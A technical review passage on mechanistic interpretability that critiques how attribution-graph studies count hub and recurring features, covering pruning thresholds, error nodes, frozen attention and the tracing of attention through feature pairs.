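*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a different kind of model, one trained on data about individual cells. It traces the connections of 4,065 features in one layer. The median feature had 284 edges to the next layers, while the best-connected one, for the negative regulation of gene expression, had 2,138. The paper describes the distribution as heavy-tailed and likens it to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links.

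The published figures support a weaker conclusion, that some features have many more edges than others. A distribution usually counts as heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than in an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with the same mean of 343 edges would put about 5% of features above 1,000 edges, but only 1.8% of the features in the study were above 1,000.

An earlier, selective analysis of 30 features in the same model found a mean of 1,737 edges per feature, five times as many. Much of the gap arises because the earlier analysis counted edges into 12 later layers instead of 3. Its mean per layer was about 145, compared with about 114 in the later analysis. It also used 200 cells per feature instead of 20, so the remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean the 30 features were unusually well connected.

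Overall connectivity can also vary between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits in the smallest of five open Pythia models contained 15% of all possible edges, compared with 3.6% in the largest. Differences between the models accounted for 93% of the variation in this percentage. The average path between two nodes was about two steps in all five models. Paths this short could come from one hub with edges to every other node, or from a dense graph with no hub.

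### Using connections to detect mistakes

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) measured the degree and betweenness of nodes to detect faulty reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built an attribution graph for each step. They used per-layer transcoders that keep the 128 most active features at each layer and token, so their results may not carry over to CLT graphs.

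They pruned each graph to the nodes and edges that carried about 80% of the influence, then calculated the mean and maximum of degree and weighted betweenness. They trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from these and many other statistics, including activations, influence scores and path lengths.

The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 92.5% on arithmetic, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative method, and 70.2% on school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, compared with 62.6%. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on the word problems, so the signs of an error depend heavily on the task.

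The statistics about connections contributed least. The table shows the score on arithmetic after Zhao and colleagues removed each group of statistics and retrained the classifier.

| Statistics removed | Score on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Degree, betweenness, density, edge weights and path lengths | 90.9% |
| Number of nodes and uncertainty of the output | 89.6% |
| Activations, influence and distribution across layers | 88.3% |

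This test shows only what each group adds to the other two. Degree might predict errors well by itself if it carries much the same information as the number of nodes. But nothing in the table suggests that hubs help much in predicting whether a step is correct.

The mean degree depends only on the numbers of nodes and edges, so it can't show whether a graph has a hub. A graph in which every node has ten edges can have the same mean as one in which most nodes have a few edges and one node has hundreds. The maximum degree is more relevant, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how degrees were distributed or which nodes had the most edges. Since their pruned graphs include error nodes, the best-connected node may not have been a feature.

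The researchers also corrected one of the model's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model had multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The researchers traced the error to a multiplication feature, which they had picked out because its activation was unusually high. With that feature off, the model did the steps in the right order. This shows that one feature can decide an answer, but the feature was not a hub in the sense of feeding many others, because it is in the last layer, where features can have edges only to output nodes.

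Properly counting node degrees in these graphs should now be easier, because Lin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer can load the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained.

### Hubs that are places in the text

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) links hubs more directly to wrong answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents that a search system has found. For each of three sets of questions, the researchers built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama-3 8B Instruct.

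They combined all the features on the same token at each layer into one node. A hub in such a graph is a place in the text where a lot of information comes together, and many different features may be responsible.

Guo and colleagues measured concentration by the highest PageRank score in each graph. A node's PageRank score is based on how much time someone following edges at random would spend there. Graphs for incorrect answers had higher maximum scores, fewer edges per node and shorter longest paths. Guo and colleagues conclude that incorrect answers depend too much on a few dominant nodes. They found similar differences in Qwen-3 8B.

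Differences in graph size could produce part of this result. PageRank scores add up to 1, so the highest score tends to be lower in a graph with more nodes. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers doesn't make their graphs the same size. Nodes late in the graph also tend to score higher if PageRank follows the edges forwards, because paths lead to them. A high score would then suggest that many paths end at a node rather than that it affects many others.

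Another of their measures is the rate of a branching pattern, which they define as two nodes with edges to the same third node. But they interpret a higher rate in correct answers as information spreading out to several nodes. The pattern they define would point to hubs with many incoming edges, while the one they describe would point to hubs with many outgoing edges.

A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than the model at judging whether answers were correct. Guo and colleagues then changed the model's attention so that it relied more on the question and less on the documents in early layers. On 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports their view that the model was using the documents badly. It doesn't show that the hubs caused the errors, because the intervention changed attention across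 whole regions of text and did not target the dominant nodes.

### Hubs that are recurring features

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "hub" for a group of features that recur across graphs in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied systems that give a language model long-term memory by having it extract facts from conversations, manage the stored facts and later answer questions from them. They built 200 graphs for each of these operations in each model, using per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models.

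In Qwen-3 8B, fact extraction and question answering shared about ten late-layer features, most of them near layer 34. For fact extraction, the hub appeared in 45 of 60 held-out graphs and was connected to 96 different types of content token. That averages only about two new types per graph, so a node could reach this total without having many edges in any one graph.

The hub seems to affect the model's answers. When the model was answering questions, removing the hub lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from the same layer. Copying the hub's activations from one question to another changed the model's top prediction in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers never changed it. The model did not switch to the other question's answer, so Mao and colleagues think the hub carries information about the context rather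 than the answer.

Shared wording may explain the recurrence within an operation, because all the prompts for an operation use one template, but it is less likely to explain why the hub appears in two operations with different templates. The researchers also repeated the analysis with A-MEM, a memory system with different prompts, and the hub's most common feature was among the top five for every operation. These features are therefore a good example of recurring features with a large effect. Determining whether they are also hubs in the usual sense would require counting their edges and comparing the counts with those of other late-layer features.

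### Features that fire together

The most explicit claim of hubs among transcoder features comes from work on co-activation networks, which link features that tend to be active at the same time. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (ICML 2026), Deng and Jin ran a million tokens of web text through two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They used transcoders with 16,384 features per layer and built a separate network for each layer.

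Deng and Jin compare these networks with the brain's cortex and find that they share four properties, with similar values. The networks have scale-free hubs, communities of features, and a mismatch between structural connections and patterns of activity. They also have a small-world structure, meaning that a feature's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other and that only a few steps separate any two features.

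None of the links within these networks could be an edge in an attribution graph, because a transcoder computes all of a layer's features from the residual stream before any of them has written to it. Two features in the same layer can be active together on every token without either affecting the other.

Features in different layers could affect each other, but firing together isn't good evidence that they do, because they may have a common cause. For example, the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates many features at once. Conversely, strongly connected features may rarely fire together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer" features, so each group tends to be active when the other is not.

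Frequent features will also fire together with many others by chance. In a million tokens, a feature active on 10% of them would coincide about 1,000 times with every unrelated feature active on 1%. Linking features by how often they coincide would therefore make the most frequent features hubs. One remedy is to use the Jaccard index of the two features' active tokens, which would be only about 0.009 for such a pair.

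Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) use this correction in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which separates the two kinds of connection. They built two graphs from features that respond to the content of a biology textbook. The first graph links features that are active in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter. The second links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next only if an active transcoder feature reads from the first feature and writes to the second. Two features can easily be linked in the first graph but not in the second.

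Before building either graph, Winnicki and colleagues removed features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook language. They argue that the graphs would otherwise have reflected the model's generic behaviour as much as the subject of the book. Generic features like these could plausibly be hubs in an unfiltered network. Deng and Jin's report that their hub features have interpretable meanings doesn't rule this out, because a feature for punctuation or a common grammatical form can also be interpretable.

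Deng and Jin found a mismatch between structure and activity, which is a reason not to treat the two as equivalent. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) also distinguishes them for attention heads, measuring structural connections from the model's weights and functional connections from correlated activity, and notes that the two may differ.

Co-activation can still help to find features worth testing. Deng, Hu and colleagues used it in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* to identify groups of sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced answers that fitted the amplified concept or relation. These interventions are the evidence that the groups matter, but they measured each group's effect on the output,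 not the effects of its features on each other. To test the hubs in Gemma 3, one could switch off a hub feature and, separately, an equally frequent feature with few links, and compare how many features in later layers change.

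## How does pruning change the answer?

Pruning determines which features and edges are left to count, so it affects measures of both recurrence and connectivity. A node that has the most outgoing edges at one threshold can have none at another.

### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Drop the signs of the edge weights and normalise each node's inputs.
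2. Compute each node's influence on the output.
3. Rank the nodes by influence and add up the values from the top. Keep nodes until the running total reaches about 80% of the total for all nodes.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the nodes that are left.
5. Give each remaining edge a score, which is the share of the target's input that it supplies multiplied by the target's influence. An output node has no outgoing edges and therefore no influence, so use its probability instead.
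6. Rank the edges by score and keep the highest until they reach about 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues chose the two thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call the values arbitrary. These defaults typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The node pass probably removes most of the edges, because removing a node also removes every edge connected to it. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep a hundredth of the edges, and the edge pass would then remove four fifths of those.

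In the toy Dallas graph, the influences of the six nodes other than the output add up to 2.35:

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| F3 "say Austin" | 0.50 | 21% |
| F1 "Texas" | 0.45 | 40% |
| F2 "say a capital" | 0.40 | 57% |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.36 | 73% |
| Error R | 0.36 | 88% |
| Token "capital" | 0.28 | 100% |

With a node threshold of 0.5, only F1, F3 and the output remain. F2 is removed, although its influence (0.40) is close to F1's (0.45). The pruned graph leads from "Texas" to "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin", and nothing in it shows that the question was about a capital. Step 4 also makes F1 the only input to F3, although F1 actually supplies half of F3's input.

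F2 is removed because, in the published pseudocode, the node pass stops before the running total exceeds the threshold. The edge pass, by contrast, includes the edge that takes the total over the threshold. F2 would have stayed if the node pass had used the same rule. In a real graph, the choice of rule affects about one node.

The same influence counts at every node it passes through, so a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the output. To measure the effect of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues recompute the completeness and replacement scores, treating pruned nodes as errors. In the toy graph, removing F2 alone lowers the replacement score from 0.64 to 0.36, because the token "capital" has no other route to the output.

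### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by only 0.04. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, so each node removed in this step has about ten times as much effect on average. But the default threshold removes 181 of the 236 nodes present at 0.95, so two researchers who counted features in this graph at these two settings would disagree about more than three quarters of the nodes.

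Published studies prune at different thresholds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* keeps the features that carry 95% of the influence. Hanna and colleagues let users of circuit-tracer choose separate thresholds for nodes and edges, and their example keeps the nodes that carry 80% of the influence and the edges that carry 95%. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses the same thresholds, as do Harrasse and colleagues, though one of their figures shows graphs pruned at 50%. When Patel and colleagues built graphs from neurons instead of transcoder features, they kept the top 150 neurons in each graph, whatever share of the influence those carried.

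### Which features drop out

Even with the same threshold, two graphs can differ greatly in size. Suppose 100 features account for 80% of the influence on one prompt, and 300 features account for it on another. The Jaccard index of the two graphs cannot exceed 100/300, or about 0.33, even if the larger graph contains every feature in the smaller one. Keeping a fixed number of nodes, as Patel and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the graphs then explain different amounts of the output.

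Merging a feature's nodes before pruning can also give a different result from merging them afterward. Ameisen and colleagues prune each token position separately. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, merges positions first and then prunes the combined graph. If pruning came first, a feature with an influence of 0.01 on each of ten tokens could lose all ten nodes. If merging came first, the feature would be a single node with an influence of about 0.10 and might well survive. The order therefore matters most for features that are active throughout a prompt, as many of the most frequently recurring features are.

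When Lindsey and colleagues pruned their graphs further for publication, they kept the nodes they had tagged by hand, so a tagged feature can remain while more influential features are removed. If they tagged the "Texas" features in one graph and the "California" features in another, features for states would appear to survive pruning reliably in a count over the published graphs, partly because the researchers had kept them. Such a count should use the graphs from before the extra pruning.

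Future methods might remove recurring features on purpose. To separate the interesting parts of a graph from the "boring" ones, Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out features that are present on every prompt in a family. That might make each graph easier to understand, but the graphs could no longer be used to measure recurrence within the family.

### Survival over many graphs

Requiring a feature to survive in every graph becomes stricter as one adds graphs. In the antonym example, 20 of the labelled features were active on all three prompts, and 10 of those survived in all three graphs. Suppose that every feature has the same chance s of surviving in a graph where it is active, and that survival in one graph is independent of survival in another. Then

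s³ = 10/20, so s ≈ 0.79

and the chance of surviving in ten graphs is s¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. Only about 2 of the 20 features would be in all ten graphs, although the average feature would be in about eight of them.

Survival is probably correlated, since a feature that matters a lot in one of the graphs is likely to matter in the others. This would make the decline slower. Three different assumptions fit the observed count of 10 out of 20:

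| Assumption | Average chance of surviving in one graph | Share in all three graphs | Share in all ten graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 features have the same chance | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 always survive, and 12 have a chance of 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 always survive, and 10 never do | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ten features missing from at least one of the three graphs could help show which assumption is closest. If all 20 features had the same chance of surviving, about eight of these ten would be in two graphs and two would be in one. Under the second assumption, about five would be in two graphs, four in one and one in none. Under the third, all ten would be in none.

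These projections also assume that the seven new prompts are like the first three. The same question in seven more languages might be similar enough, but questions about other subjects probably would not be.

A more useful measure is the average share of graphs in which a feature survives pruning when it is active. Adding similar prompts makes this average more precise but does not lower it.

### Sparsity from training and from pruning

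A small graph can come from training a transcoder with few active features or from pruning heavily. In their August 2025 review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compared these approaches using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with the same design but different levels of sparsity. They pruned the resulting graphs at different thresholds and compared the replacement scores of graphs that ended up equally sparse. Combining the two approaches gave better scores than leaving the graphs unpruned or pruning them too much.

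One recommendation is to train a transcoder to have about 5–10 times as many active features per token as one wants in the final graph. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder should have 100 to 200 active. The tenfold reduction in Anthropic's graphs is at the upper end of this range.

Pruning according to this advice removes 80% to 90% of the active features, so an average one would have only a 10% to 20% chance of surviving in a given graph. The features in the antonym example survived much more often, but the researchers had picked them out and labelled them for their role in the answer.

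A feature missing from a graph was probably inactive if the transcoder is very sparse and pruning is light, but it may well have been active with little influence if the transcoder is less sparse and pruning is heavy. Two sets of graphs could therefore be the same size and show the same recurrence for different reasons.

The recommendation is based on how well individual graphs trace the output back to the prompt. A different balance might be better for finding features that recur across prompts. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages feature splitting, so a less sparse transcoder might have more general features that are active on more prompts.

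### Effects on hubs

Influence measures a node's contribution to the next token, so pruning removes features that mainly do something else. Suppose feature P has edges to 200 later features, most of which help the model track the topic but have little effect on the next word. If pruning removes 190 of them, P is left with 10 outgoing edges. Feature Q has only 40 outgoing edges, but 30 of them lead to features that promote the answer and survive pruning. Q therefore has fewer outgoing edges than P in the full graph but more in the pruned one.

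The edge pass also favours influential targets. Because an edge's score includes the influence of its target, a weak input to an influential node can outrank a much stronger input to a less influential one. Suppose that the edge pass keeps edges with scores of at least 0.005:

| Target's influence | Smallest input share that survives | Most incoming edges possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an output with a probability of 1) | 0.5% | 200 |
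| 0.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10 |

Influential nodes tend to have more incoming edges after pruning, even if all nodes started with the same number. A "say X" feature that seems to combine dozens of inputs may have kept them only because it is close to the output.

Degree is also sensitive to the edge threshold. In the toy graph with all its nodes, the error node R has more outgoing edges than any other node, but they are also the weakest edges in the graph:

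| Edge threshold | Edges left | Outgoing edges of R | Outgoing edges of F1 "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

R goes from having the most outgoing edges to having none, even though the model, prompt and transcoder stay the same. Pruning does not affect the total strength of a node's outgoing edges if it is measured beforehand, so this is a better measure for comparing studies that use pruning thresholds of 95% and 98%.

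Pruning also changes path lengths. Zhao and colleagues describe the shortest path from a token to the output as a particularly important statistic for detecting faulty reasoning, and they measure it on pruned graphs. In the toy graph, lowering the edge threshold to 0.55 removes the direct edge from "Texas" to "Austin", so the shortest path from "Dallas" to the output grows from two steps to three.

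### How much of a graph is stable?

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much the choice of thresholds matters in real graphs, using open CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and short factual prompts on subjects such as capitals and arithmetic. One analysis compared three pruning settings. The strictest, with a node threshold of 0.6 and an edge threshold of 0.95, left 625 edges. Based on the reported percentages, the middle setting (0.8 and 0.98) left roughly 6,800 edges and the loosest (0.9 and 0.99) left about 25,000.

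Only 2.5% of the edges appeared at all three settings. But this figure is a poor measure of stability. Each stricter graph is contained in the looser ones, so the edges that appear at all three settings are the edges of the strictest graph.

Parekh also combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and the reverse. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 leaves few nodes but many of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 leaves more nodes but removes more of their edges. Across nine such combinations, the edges in two graphs of the same prompt pruned with different combinations had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. An edge overlap of 0.33 between graphs of different prompts could therefore come from the thresholds alone if the two graphs used different ones.

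He gave each edge a stability score, which is the share of the B settings at which it survives:

s(e) = (number of settings at which edge e survives) / B

He calls the edges with a score of 1 the consensus circuit. To test whether this circuit affects the model's output, he replaced its nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared at any setting.

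Nodes matched to the consensus nodes by influence produced a shift of only 1.6. This suggests that stability provides information that influence does not, but the match may have been poor. Stable edges have much higher influence than unstable ones, so too few other nodes may have had similar influence. In a separate test, stability correlated only weakly with the effect of removing parts of the graph (rank correlation 0.29). Stability is therefore a good check on the choice of thresholds, but it does not replace testing what a feature does.

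### A sound procedure

A study of recurrence or hubs can limit these problems by treating pruning as something to vary:

1. Choose the prompts, and decide what will count as the same feature, before looking at the graphs.
2. Before pruning, record every feature's activation, influence and total outgoing strength on each prompt. Hanna and colleagues' library returns the full table of direct effects, which makes this possible.
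3. Note any limit on the size of the unpruned graph, such as the cap of 7,500 features that Hanna and Ameisen used.
4. Prune the same graphs at several node thresholds and several edge thresholds, including combinations of strict and loose ones. Repeat the comparison with a fixed number of nodes per graph.
5. Report the results at every setting, and rely on the comparisons that hold throughout.

Step 4 takes little time, because one can prune the same graph many times without rebuilding it. Parekh's full procedure added 0.19 seconds per prompt, or 5.5% of the time needed to build the graph.

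The last step uses comparisons because any node count changes with the threshold. If a feature appears in 90% of graphs at a node threshold of 0.95 and in 40% at 0.7, it has no single recurrence rate. But if a second, equally active feature appears in 60% and 10% of the same graphs at those thresholds, the first feature is more common at both.

For some questions, one can avoid thresholds by averaging each feature's influence over all the prompts, counting it as 0 where the feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues ranked refusal features this way. F1 and F2 from the toy graph would then score 0.45 and 0.40, whereas a threshold would count one as present and the other as absent.

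Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the pruning of their Gemma 3 4B graphs to keep between 10 and 100 features per token. In late layers, the share of nodes that were neuron features hardly changed. In early layers, that share was at most 33% in any of the transcoders tested, and it fell further as pruning became stricter. The late-layer result therefore holds at any reasonable threshold, but a figure for the early layers means little without the threshold used.

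## What do error nodes and frozen attention hide?

A researcher can undo pruning by raising a threshold, but some of the model's computation is missing even from the full graph. The local replacement model treats the transcoder's errors and the attention patterns as constants, so the graph cannot show what produced them. The graph also leaves out any feature that is inactive on the prompt, even if the answer depends on that feature staying off.

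### Paths that break at an error node

The MLP output behind an error node depends on what earlier features wrote to the residual stream, but the graph has no edges into the node. Suppose a "Texas" feature promotes "Austin" partly through a computation that the transcoder missed. The graph shows this part of the effect only as a path from the error node to "Austin" and attributes none of it to the "Texas" feature.

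The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The exact match between the local replacement model and the original is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error nodes would contain every MLP output in full.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs still had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, and losses build up along a path. For the patent prompt, the completeness score of 0.80 means about a fifth of the inputs, weighted by influence, come from error nodes. If every step loses a fifth, 64% of the influence is left after two steps and 51% after three. The graph's replacement score of 0.61 is about what we would expect if paths averaged slightly more than two steps.

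A transcoder's average error is only a rough guide to how much the errors matter in a graph. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report an attempt to make error nodes less important by fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2. The replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original's, with the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) falling from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of unexplained variance stayed at about 0.23, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a mismatch between measures. Their transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based replacements, but they matched the original model's predictions substantially worse than either. It is safer to report the error share of each graph than to rely on one figure for the transcoder.

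### A request that the transcoder could not read

In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which begins "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs". Refusal-related features are active on the tokens that introduce the Assistant's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. They think the CLT probably fails here because the text is so unlike its usual input.

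Such a graph could distort a count of recurring features. It contains refusal features, as graphs for other harmful requests do, but lacks the features for specific dangers that normally feed them. The model might recognise scrambled requests by a different route, or it might equally represent the danger in the usual way, but in a form that the CLT doesn't pick up on these tokens.

Error nodes also take up places in a pruned graph that features could have filled, because pruning ranks both by influence. If errors account for half of the total influence on one prompt and a tenth on another, the first graph will tend to keep fewer features at the same threshold. Features will therefore seem to recur less on unusual prompts, where the transcoder does worst. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits, so the problem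 is probably not limited to scrambled text.

### How much influence could the errors hide?

One can put a limit on the influence that a feature might have through error nodes. Let I_s be the influence of feature s in the graph, and let e_t be the share of node t's input that comes from errors. In the extreme case, s is the true source of every error input to the nodes after it, and its influence would be

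I_s + Σ_t e_t · I_t

where the sum runs over all the nodes that s could affect, and the output counts with an influence of 1.

In the toy Dallas graph, assume that F1 ("Texas") is early enough to affect F2 ("say a capital"). Errors supply 0.1 of the output's input, 0.1 of F3's and 0.3 of F2's. The limit for F1 is

0.45 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.72

F2 can act only on F3 and the output, so its limit is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. F3 can act only on the output.

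| Node | Influence in the graph | Highest influence if it caused all later error inputs |
|---|---|---|
| F3 "say Austin" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| F1 "Texas" | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| F2 "say a capital" | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The ranges overlap, so the graph doesn't show which feature has the most influence. The three features can't all reach their upper limits at once, because that would count the same error inputs more than once. But F2, which ranks last in the graph, could have the most influence. If F2 caused the error inputs to F3 and the output, and F1 contributed nothing to the error input to F2, the influences would be 0.55 for F2, 0.50 for F3 and 0.45 for F1.

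Early features have the widest ranges because more nodes come after them. For a feature early enough to affect every node with an error input, the possible increase equals the total influence of the error nodes, which is 1 minus the replacement score, or 0.39 in the graph for the patent prompt. A claim that an early feature is unimportant is therefore less certain than the same claim about a late one.

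A single feature is very unlikely to cause every error, so most features are probably much nearer the bottom of their range than the top. The calculation also assumes that the graph's edges are correct and that hidden effects don't cancel. If an error input of 0.1 is really the sum of 0.5 from one feature and −0.4 from another, both features matter more than the upper limit allows.

### Error nodes that look like hubs

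An error node can look like a hub because of how researchers draw the graph. In the case-study figures for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues merged the error nodes of all layers into one node per token. If a token in an 18-layer model had 18 error nodes, each with edges to five targets that no other error node shared, the merged node would have 90 outgoing edges.

The toy graph also merges the errors of all tokens. If R's four outgoing edges came from four separate error terms, no error node would have more than one outgoing edge.

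Merged error nodes would also top any list of recurring nodes, since nearly every token in every graph can have one. But a recurring feature is the same unit each time because its encoder and decoder vectors are fixed, whereas Hanna and Ameisen stress that an error term is specific to one input. The error nodes on the last token of two prompts may have nothing in common except their label.

Scoring a pruned graph can enlarge the error nodes further. *The Circuits Research Landscape* calculates a pruned graph's replacement score by adding the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and token. Some of that node's influence then comes from features that the transcoder did find. Because the effects are added before taking absolute values, a removed feature that raises a target can also cancel an error that lowers it. A search for hubs should keep the error nodes separate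 by layer and token, leave pruned features out of them, and rank features separately from errors.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A feature can change the answer by changing which token an attention head attends to. The graph has no edge for that effect because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

In the graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer "DAG", so it would look unimportant by any count of edges. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by directing attention, perhaps because the model has to know which initial comes next. If so, the graph omits the word's main contribution because attention is frozen.

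The usual validation experiments would not reveal this either, because the researchers also hold attention patterns fixed when they suppress or amplify features. The rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence and the effect of removing it is therefore evidence only about effects under fixed attention, not about the effects features have by changing attention patterns.

For some prompts, the graph leaves out the whole explanation for the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The main path in the graph for its answer, "B", starts at a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but nothing in the graph explains why the model chose that option. The researchers found three "correct answer" features that seem to fire on the right option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that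 these were crucial. They are good candidates for recurring features, but a study relying on the original graph's edges would have missed what they do.

The model's normalisation denominators are frozen too. A feature that makes the residual stream larger reduces the relative size of everything else in it, and the graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is one reason effect sizes in the local replacement model can differ greatly from those in the original model.

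### Tracing attention through pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to add the missing information. A head compares the residual stream at the token that is looking (the query) with the residual stream at each token it could look at (the keys). If one writes both as sums of features, the score for a query and a key becomes a sum over pairs:

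score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (v_i · W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here i runs over the features at the query and j over those at the key. The a's are their activations, the v's are their vectors, and W_QK is the head's matrix. Suppose an "opposite" feature at the query has an activation of 2, an "adjective" feature at the key has an activation of 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing.

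These effects are hard to include in a count of edges because each belongs to a pair of features rather than a single feature. If each token has 100 active features, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every query and key. A token's score also doesn't fully determine how much attention it receives, because the head divides its attention among all the keys. A feature can therefore increase attention to one token by lowering the score of another. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases.

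The second part of the method measures how much each head contributes to an edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph because an edge can pass through a chain of heads in different layers. With five layers of ten heads between two features, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible chains, because a chain can use any one of the ten heads in a layer or skip the layer. This count ignores the choice of tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each path along an edge passes through at most one head.

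They also tried two other designs. One was the multitoken transcoder, which gives each feature its own mixture of the model's attention patterns, according to Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The other used autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. Both led to larger errors overall, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs. The design they chose has a different drawback, since effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. A hub count from these graphs would not be comparable with one from CLT graphs, where a single edge can cross many layers.

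### What the method found

The simplest test used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model copied the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. They then removed these features at "Sally" only from the heads' calculation of where to attend. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct evidence that a feature can be essential to an output solely through its effect on attention. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending to "Sally".

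The French version of the antonym prompt gave a similar result. The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but did not explain why the meaning was reversed. It included "opposite" features but understated their role. The new method showed that a limited set of heads carried these edges, and that "opposite" features at the query helped direct them. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features there, the model began to suggest synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

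For the question about World War II, the attention heads matched "correct answer" features on the option with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. After explaining this attention pattern, Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model identified 1945 as correct. They traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

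### Recurring heads instead of recurring features

So far the method has revealed recurring heads more clearly than recurring features. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance and discordance heads. Replacing a single "yellow" feature with a "red" one at the query changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

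The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, but the relevant features in that case represent the number 5 and numbers separated by intervals of 5. Counting shared features would show little overlap between the parts of the two graphs that check the statements, even though the heads seem to be the same.

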